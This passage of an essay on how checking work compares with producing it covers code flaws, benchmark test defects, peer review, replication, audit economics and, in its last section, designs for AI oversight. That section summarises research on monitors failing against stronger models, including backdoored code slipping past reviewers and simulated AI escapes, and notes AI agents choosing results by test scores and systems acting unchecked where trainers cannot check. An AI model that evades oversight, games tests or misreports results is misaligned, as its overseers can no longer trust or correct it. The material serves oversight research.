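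OpenAI's critic model identified both attacks and suggested comparing whole folder names. In the function above, that would protect the payroll file but wouldn't stop the link, because comparing names doesn't show where a link leads. A programmer who knows about links can make the function follow them before the check with a small change to one line, but a reviewer has to think of links without a faulty line about them as a clue. This flaw is therefore easier to avoid than to find in someone else's code, and easier still to confirm, since anyone can try the attack.

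### Rice's theorem

No program can answer such questions for all code. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program P halts, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then sorts a list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P halts and never returns anything if P runs forever. Checking the new program would show whether P halts, which no algorithm can always determine. With small changes, the argument works for any property of this kind.

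As with halting, a checker can get around this limit by rejecting some good programs. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects some code that uses memory safely. In return, it rules out whole classes of memory errors in code that stays within the language's safe subset. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the rejected code in a form the compiler can check.

### Tests that reject right code

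Developers mostly check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, checks models' code this way. A model sees the problem description and the existing code, but not the tests, and succeeds only if its change passes all the tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

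OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
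| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one, but the tests check all three.

The auditors picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Some models also passed unfair tests, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning.

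Tests for very simple programs can have the same fault. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a test of a sorting program may require items that tie to appear in a particular order, although the specification doesn't. If a program sorts customers by surname, for example, two customers called Smith may appear in either order.

Tests may also suit one programmer's habits and reject correct programs written differently. Chen and colleagues examined tests written by Qwen2.5-14B that a reference program had passed. These tests rejected 1% of correct programs by models from the same family and 6% of correct programs by models from other families.

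### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgments and found 200 tasks broken. Engineers found 249 broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

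This audit also found lenient tests, which checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The difference fits the earlier finding that models are bad at noticing omissions, but the two groups may also have chosen differently when a task had several flaws.

Lenient tests are easy to overlook, because a wrong program that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find lenient tests. Strict tests understate a model's ability and lenient ones overstate it, and the two errors need not cancel out. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

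A test can also accept wrong code because its author derived the expected result from that code. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but its program mistakenly requires more than €50. Someone who reads only the program may write a test that expects a delivery charge on a €50 order. The faulty program would pass this test, and a correct one would fail it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that people usually judge systems that generate tests by whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code they run. Judging the systems this way rewards tests that copy bugs from the code.

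### Writing an expected result and judging one

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models judged programs better than they wrote tests for them. They cite one study with an apparently opposite result. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that models were up to 13.3% more accurate on average at writing test oracles than at judging them. (Here an oracle is the part of a test that states the expected result, not the imaginary device from complexity theory.)

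One study tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral on code from 24 Java projects. In the judging task, a model was given some code, the start of a test and a proposed oracle (the check that decides whether the test passes), and answered in one word whether the oracle was correct. The code contained a planted bug in half of the cases, and the oracle was wrong in half. Overall accuracy ranged from 52% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. In the writing task, the model supplied the oracle itself, which counted as correct if the test ran and passed.

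This comparison favours writing. The code in the writing task was always correct, so a model could be right by copying the code's behaviour. It could also choose an easy claim, such as that the result isn't empty, much as the maker in Wentworth's halting example can choose an easy program. In the judging task, it had to judge whatever oracle it received, and the wrong oracles came from models' failed attempts at the writing task.

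Chen and colleagues consider the two results compatible. Their models judged programs, not oracles, and had to write whole sets of tests that accept every correct program. Writing one true statement about a program can be easy even when writing a complete set of tests is hard.

More importantly, Konstantinou and colleagues found that the models' judgments tended to follow the code. When GPT-4o-mini was given the full code and documentation, it accepted 60% of the correct oracles if the code was correct, but only 47% if the code had a bug. Its accuracy on developer-written tests also fell from 62.5% to 47.1% when the researchers replaced descriptive names, such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath", with meaningless ones. These models are old, and newer ones are probably much more accurate. But any judge needs some evidence of what the programmer intended, and faulty code provides misleading evidence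 of that.

### Reading the code

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could find bugs by reading code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write criticisms that people rated highly.

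CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues say this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know particular software libraries. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

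CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer criticisms reported more real bugs but also more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's criticisms caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who saw its criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the criticism helped, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

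These experiments used short, single-file code and did not cover bugs spread over many lines. More recent models judge short programs well. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.92 in Chen and colleagues' tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better. But those programs came with a description of what they should do and did not have to withstand an attacker. Attackers who have access to the code can also use such models to look for flaws.

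### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double code changes per engineer within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3.

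| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

AI made it possible for the company to write far more code, but people did not do correspondingly more careful reading. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By these figures, for every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

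The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or much of the earlier human review had found little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hard-to-maintain code and defects that nobody has noticed, so an undiscovered security flaw wouldn't show up in either measure.

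The researchers' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase per developer. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the growth AI caused. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see less growth.

Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

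### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification replaces reading and testing with a proof that a program meets a formal specification on every input. A computer checks the proof, as with a mathematical theorem in Lean. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because the programmer only has to prove something about one program, which she can write with the proof in mind.

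Someone still has to get the specification right. A specification for a sorting program must say that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. If it required only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

Critics object that specifying a program can take as much work as writing it. A client who orders part of an app may not understand what she wants well enough to state it formally. In 2009, a research group in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, the specification about 4,900 and the proof about 200,000. AI may now be able to write much of such a proof, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, but people would still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

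The objection is much weaker when the specification is short. The two requirements for sorting stay the same however complicated the sorting method is. When an AI rewrites a slow program to make it faster, the old program can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that both always give the same output. A single rule, such as that a program never reads memory outside its own data, can cover thousands of lines of code. These approaches don't help when the request is for an app that customers will enjoy using.

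A short specification can still depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. For the function at the start of this section, the specification might be that every file the function opens lies inside "/safedir". To prove this, the programmer needs a formal description of how the computer stores files. If that description leaves out links, she can fix the check on folder names and complete the proof, but an attacker can still use a link to read the payroll file.

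## Research claims and expert services whose quality is hard to check

A successful attack on a program proves that the program had a flaw, but a mistaken research finding may never fail so visibly. Suppose a paper reports that a teaching method slightly raises test scores, when it actually does nothing. Scores at schools that adopt it will rise in some years and fall in others, as they did before, so the schools may not notice the mistake. Readers therefore depend heavily on peer review.

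### Two committees for the same papers

The organizers of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, have twice tested how much a paper's fate depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and again in 2021, they sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the first experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, compared it with the second:

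| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The 77% agreement that Leike cites is the 2021 result. It counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers. Most agreement was about rejections, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed even less on the very best papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

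Careless reviewing can't explain all of this. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time. For the 2014 reviews, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

After they corrected for leniency, the first and last parts each accounted for half the variation. "Quality" here means only the part of the score that reviewers share, so it would include any shared prejudice.

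These experiments measure whether another judge would give the same verdict (reliability), not whether the verdict is right (validity). Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both selected papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly even though this is a poor way to judge papers.

For evidence of whether the review scores were valid, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 submissions had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be too harsh, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A paper can also attract citations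 without being correct.

### What a paper doesn't show

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper, so they can't compare its averages with the measurements behind them. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained a spreadsheet of individual patient data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without.

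The 44% is not an estimate for all trials, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only when he was suspicious, and the journal later requested them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. The judgments were also his own, and some of the false data may have been honest mistakes. But the spreadsheets revealed problems that weren't visible in the papers, such as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. Even with the spreadsheets, he missed some problems. In one trial, he noticed repeated sequences only when the authors submitted their fourth revision, and they explained that a medical student had made up the data.

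In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) studied 209 of one journal's submissions from 2019 and 2020. They counted 35 with problems serious enough to justify retraction. The journal had patient-level data for all 35, but 84% of the 209 papers offered readers no such data.

A paper can also mislead with genuine data if it leaves out analyses that didn't support its conclusion. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent analyses where there is no real effect has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only the significant result can't tell it from an honestly reported finding.

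Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering their plans publicly before they collect data. Bramley and colleagues examined 209 trials and found that 93% were registered, but they could match a registered analysis plan to the paper for only 5%. Results that just reached statistical significance were also much more common than results that just missed it, which suggests that some researchers had selected what to report.

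Papers by AI systems can have the same fault. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out experiments and write them up. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the final test data, which inflates the results. When a language model audited the papers for this and other faults, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the research logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. An AI system can record everything it tried, which human researchers rarely do, so if developers released the logs, auditors could have more to examine in AI-written research than in human research.

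### Repeating the study

A replication repeats a study with new data. It can expose an invented or lucky result without anyone finding the fault in the original paper, but it may take as much work as the original study. In a project the Open Science Collaboration published in 2015, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026).

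A much broader project, SCORE, published its results in April 2026. Its 865 researchers studied papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. By the most common criterion, a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

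A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The replications were nearly certain to detect an effect as large as the original one, but they could miss a much smaller real effect. A replication may also differ from the original study in a way that matters. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria the researchers used. They also couldn't attempt every study they sampled, so the 164 papers are not a random selection.

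Rerunning the original analysis on the original data takes less work than repeating the study, but it can only show whether the calculation was right. It also requires the data, which SCORE found for only 24% of 600 papers, as the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports. The researchers tested 143 papers and exactly reproduced the published result for 54% of them.

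### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Replicating every study would be too expensive, so SCORE also asked people to predict which of 3,000 papers would replicate. One team ran prediction markets, where participants trade assets that pay out if a replication succeeds, and used the price to estimate the probability of success. Another team had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates.

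*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. With so few replications, either figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

Suppose half of all claims replicate, and forecasters are right 70% of the time both about claims that will replicate and about those that won't. Then 70% of the claims they endorse will replicate, and 30% will still fail. That is a filtering gain of 20 points, in the sense used earlier for language models, for a small fraction of the cost of replication.

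In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication outcomes, with a wide margin of error. They conclude that a replication is much more informative than a forecast. Forecasts therefore seem most useful for deciding which studies to repeat. Forecasters usually work from the published paper, so a fabricated study that looks large and careful may well impress them.

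Automatic forecasts have been less dependable. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's automatic systems failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. A public competition then produced better ones. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures:

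| | Claims | Teams that beat a constant forecast of 50% | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| Round 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| Round 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

These results somewhat overstate the systems' performance, because they use each team's best set of predictions, which nobody could have identified before the outcomes were known.

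### AI research that its experts rejected

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and workshops to show that their systems can do research. An acceptance is weak evidence of this if nobody knows how many papers the developer submitted. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submits ten papers, each with a 15% chance of acceptance, has about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

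Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent (a system that plans and carries out a task by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

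Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. But they gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, then concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this universal claim, based on a handful of examples, "a huge leap".

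The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewer, a copy that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the experts' objections but listed the most serious among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this points to a generator–verifier gap, since the AI reviewer recognized that the papers were inadequate but the agents couldn't write adequate ones. They say they can't establish how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Including some good human-written papers would test whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much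 weight.

Two papers are a small sample. The expert judges also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in similar failures, and the researchers plan to test newer models. The judges' verdicts are more trustworthy than an ordinary conference decision because the judges had already spent months on the same questions. But this kind of judging is hard to scale, because each review took days from someone who had already done the research.

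### Repairs that the customer can't judge

People who hire a mechanic, a doctor or a lawyer often know even less about the work than a reviewer knows about a paper. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before purchase (as with a chair's colour), from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them (as with a restaurant meal). In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

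Suppose a car shakes because either a bolt is loose or a joint is worn. Tightening the bolt costs the mechanic €50 in time and materials, and he charges €100. Replacing the joint costs him €250, and he charges €350. The larger repair includes tightening the bolt, so it stops the shaking in either case.

| Fault | Repair | Bill | Mechanic's profit | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | Bolt | €100 | €50 | Honest |
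| Bolt | Joint | €350 | €100 | Overtreatment |
| Bolt | Bolt | €350 | €300 | Overcharging |
| Joint | Joint | €350 | €100 | Honest |
| Joint | Bolt | €350 | €300 | Undertreatment and overcharging |

Overtreatment means doing more than the car needs, undertreatment means doing too little, and overcharging means billing for work the mechanic didn't do. The car stops shaking in the first four rows, so the owner can detect a problem only in the last row. Overtreatment wastes €200 of work and parts. Overcharging wastes nothing directly, but it takes €250 from the owner, and people who expect it may not bring in their cars at all.

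### Liability and verifiability

One rule that could help is liability, which requires the mechanic to cure the shaking and so prevents undertreatment. If the owner still can't see which repair was done, the mechanic will do the cheapest repair that works and charge for the more expensive one. Owners who expect this can agree on a flat price. If the two faults are equally common, the average repair costs the mechanic €150, so a flat price of €200 gives him an average profit of €50. Because the price is the same for either repair, he gains nothing by overtreating.

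Under verifiability, the owner can see which repair the mechanic did, for instance because the mechanic has to hand over the old joint. The mechanic then can't charge for parts he never replaced, but he can still do the wrong repair. He has no reason to if both repairs earn him the same profit, as they would at prices of €100 and €300.

In theory, either liability or verifiability can lead to the right repairs. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, but verifiability had at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and led to the most trade, but it did not make the market more efficient when sellers could undertreat.

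Verifiability may have had little effect because it depends on prices that remove the incentive to do the wrong repair, and on customers understanding why those prices matter. Liability requires less of customers, who only have to notice whether the problem is gone.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 study of AI in markets for expert services, cites research which found that insurance coverage makes sellers less honest. This may be because customers have less reason to question a bill that their insurer pays.

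### Remedies when the expert knows more

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and has different interests. Each of the usual remedies deals with only some kinds of cheating.

Holding experts liable for failure works when the failure is visible and clearly their fault. A mechanic can guarantee that a car will stop shaking, but a surgeon can't guarantee that a patient will recover, and some patients would have recovered without surgery. Fear of being sued may also lead the surgeon to order unnecessary tests.

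Reputation depends on what customers can report. A car owner who was sold unnecessary repairs still drives away in a working car and may well recommend the mechanic. Mechanics can therefore get bad reviews for undertreatment but good ones for overtreatment.

The customer can also pay one person for the diagnosis and another for the repair. An inspector with a fixed fee earns nothing extra by recommending a new joint. But the customer has to pay for two visits, the inspector has little reason to be thorough, and a mechanic might secretly pay him for referrals.

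### How many audits deter cheating

Another remedy is to audit some jobs at random. Suppose a mechanic gains g by cheating on a job, and an auditor examines a share a of all jobs. An audit detects cheating with probability d, so the overall chance of being caught is ad. If he's caught, he loses the gain and pays a penalty P. His expected profit from cheating is

(1 − ad)g − adP.

This is negative, and cheating stops paying, when

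a > g / (d(g + P)).

Overcharging for the joint gains him €250. If getting caught means losing that gain and paying a €2,250 penalty, and an audit detects 80% of cheating, then auditing more than one job in eight makes overcharging unprofitable on average (250 / (0.8 × 2,500) = 12.5%).

The required audit rate rises quickly as detection gets worse. If an audit detected only 5% of cheating, the formula would give 200%, so even auditing every job wouldn't deter him unless the penalty exceeded 19 times the gain, or €4,750. Access to the underlying records therefore matters a lot. A journal that checks every paper but never sees the data may deter less fraud than one that inspects the data for a random tenth of its papers.

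Audits that wrongly condemn honest work also deter less, because honesty then offers less protection. If the auditor in the example also fined 10% of the honest mechanics she examined, without changing what they earned, the required rate would rise from 12.5% to about 14%. The formula assumes that the mechanic can pay the penalty. If he would go bankrupt at €1,000, a larger penalty wouldn't deter him any more.

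### When nobody gains by checking

So far the auditor has checked as often as necessary. But checking takes effort, and if cheating is rare, she will almost always find nothing. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. Researchers have studied it in blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without having to trust each other. Some of these computers are supposed to check the others' work.

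*opML* (2024), which proposes a way to run machine-learning models for a blockchain, gives a simple version. Let c be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat, and L the verifier's own loss if the cheat succeeds. If a share p of submissions are dishonest and a check always detects it, checking one gains her p(R + L) on average. She therefore has no reason to check when

p < c / (R + L).

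If a check costs €20, catching a dishonest submission earns €300 and approving one loses €100, then checking is worth the money only when more than 5% of submissions are dishonest. At 4%, a check brings in €16 on average, less than it costs, so a selfish verifier approves everything unread. Once others realize this, they can cheat freely until the dishonest share rises above 5%.

*It Takes Two* (2024) states the general result that no system of rewards can make it stable for the prover always to be honest and the verifier always to check. If the prover never cheats, a verifier who reports "success" without looking is always right and avoids the work of checking. A larger reward lowers the rate of cheating at which checking becomes worthwhile, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

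Higher penalties don't solve this either. In the simple game, the two sides are in balance when cheating is just common enough to make checking worthwhile, at 5%, and checking is just common enough to make cheating unprofitable. A higher penalty lets the verifier deter cheating with fewer checks, but the 5% depends only on the verifier's costs and rewards. In the long run, the verifier checks less and the rate of cheating stays the same.

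An authority can avoid this cycle by committing itself to a fixed rate of audits and paying auditors for each one, whether or not they find anything. It must then ensure that they actually do the checks. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which concerns checks on the training of AI models, states a version of the theorem for verifiers who report only "Success" or "Fail". An authority could also require auditors to report something that only a real check would reveal, such as an intermediate result of the calculation.

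It could also plant errors. If 10% of submissions contain a planted error, and finding one earns the €300 reward, each check brings in at least €30 on average and costs €20. Checking is then profitable even if nobody else cheats, as long as the verifier can't tell which submissions have planted errors.

Peer reviewers face a similar dilemma. NeurIPS didn't pay its reviewers in 2021, and a reviewer who overlooks invented data will probably never hear about it. A journal could occasionally send reviewers a paper with planted faults and reward those who find them. This would take some of their time, but like Litvak's planted errors, it would also give a detection rate, which the journal needs to decide how many papers to audit.

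## What the gap implies for the design of AI oversight

People who oversee an AI system can demand a certificate for its claims, have another model look for flaws, split the work into parts they can judge, wait for the outcome, or restrict what the system may do. Each design relies on the judge having a different advantage and fails when that advantage disappears. A single task may need all five, for example when a town asks an AI system to plan a plant that turns river water into drinking water.

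### Five checks on a plan for a water-treatment plant

Some claims in the plan are exact enough for a certificate, though "the town's water will be safe" is too vague. Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, so the plan might include a tank that holds 600 cubic metres, with 20 cubic metres flowing through it each minute, which gives the chlorine 30 minutes. An engineer can check the division in seconds, and a computer could check a much longer calculation covering every pump and pipe. Oversight by certificate assumes that checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. If the check is sound, it doesn't matter how clever or dishonest the planner is. But 30 minutes is an average, and in a badly shaped tank some of the water takes a shortcut from the inlet to the outlet, so the chlorine has less time to work on it.

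A second model might point out that the backup pump draws its power from the same cable as the main pump. The engineers may have overlooked this, but they can confirm it from the drawings in a few minutes. Asking a critic for flaws assumes that it will find them and that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on the test tasks than either the model or the people did alone. The design fails if the critic misses the same flaws as the planner, because a report of no flaws is then little evidence that the plan is sound. It also fails if the engineers can't confirm what the critic reports, for instance that a pipe lining will start to release a harmful substance after 20 years.

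The town could also have separate specialists judge the chemistry, the pipes, the electrical supply and the budget. This works if each part is easier to judge than the whole plan, and if the verdicts combine in a simple way. A chemist may correctly find the new water safe when it leaves the plant, and a pipe engineer may correctly find the town's old lead pipes safe with the water they carry now. But if the new water is more corrosive, it will dissolve lead from the pipes. Four approvals also give little more assurance than one if the specialists all rely on the same forecast of the river's flow, because an error in the forecast could mislead them all.

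A small pilot plant with daily water tests would expose many faults even if nobody understood the plan. Relying on such tests assumes that people can judge results more easily than reasoning, and that the results arrive in time to correct a mistake. Daily tests won't show how the plant copes with a once-a-century flood, and a contaminant that slightly raises the cancer rate might take decades to show up. Even after an obvious failure, people may not know what to correct. In the discussion of *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth describes a project that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker can't tell whether his own part was to blame.

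The town can limit the harm from mistakes in whatever remains unchecked. It might let the AI system set the chlorine dose, but install a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous amount. The engineers then only have to check that the pump can't overdose the water, not that the control program will never try to. This works as long as people can recognize which dangers need a limit and can verify that the limit holds. It fails if the system can cause harm in a way nobody thought to restrict, such as switching off the filters. The town also loses whatever the system could have achieved with more freedom.

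### When the generator outgrows the judge

A sound certificate is equally reliable however capable the planner is, but the other designs become less reliable as the planner improves. A critic has to improve too, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. The parts of a plan may become too complex for the specialists, and a more capable system may find more ways around a restriction. In his 2023 talk, Leike also worries that a system may learn which tasks its trainers can't check and act without constraint on those.

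To measure whether an AI assistant helps people judge, he suggests trials like OpenAI's experiment with misleading summaries, except that a model as strong as the assistant would add the flaws. But the assistant may notice that a flaw looks out of place without understanding why it is wrong. The trial would then overstate how well the assistant detects natural mistakes.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak models in place of human judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. When they chose at random whether the consultant argued for the right or the wrong answer, judges did better with debate on every kind of task, including mathematics, programming and logic.

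Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, later asked how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had many models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Each model received one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H. The predicted chance that the Guard wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

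as in chess. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rise in a straight line, then level off once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the oversight games, they fitted these relations and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher:

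| Game | Guard's task | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy among them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
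| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. The slopes are more encouraging, because better judges were right more often while better debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because a persuasive debater on the wrong side faces an equally persuasive opponent. This held for three of the four sets of questions. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

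The success rates are calculations from the fitted lines, and they allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, and the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard:

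| Stages | Guard's chance in each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

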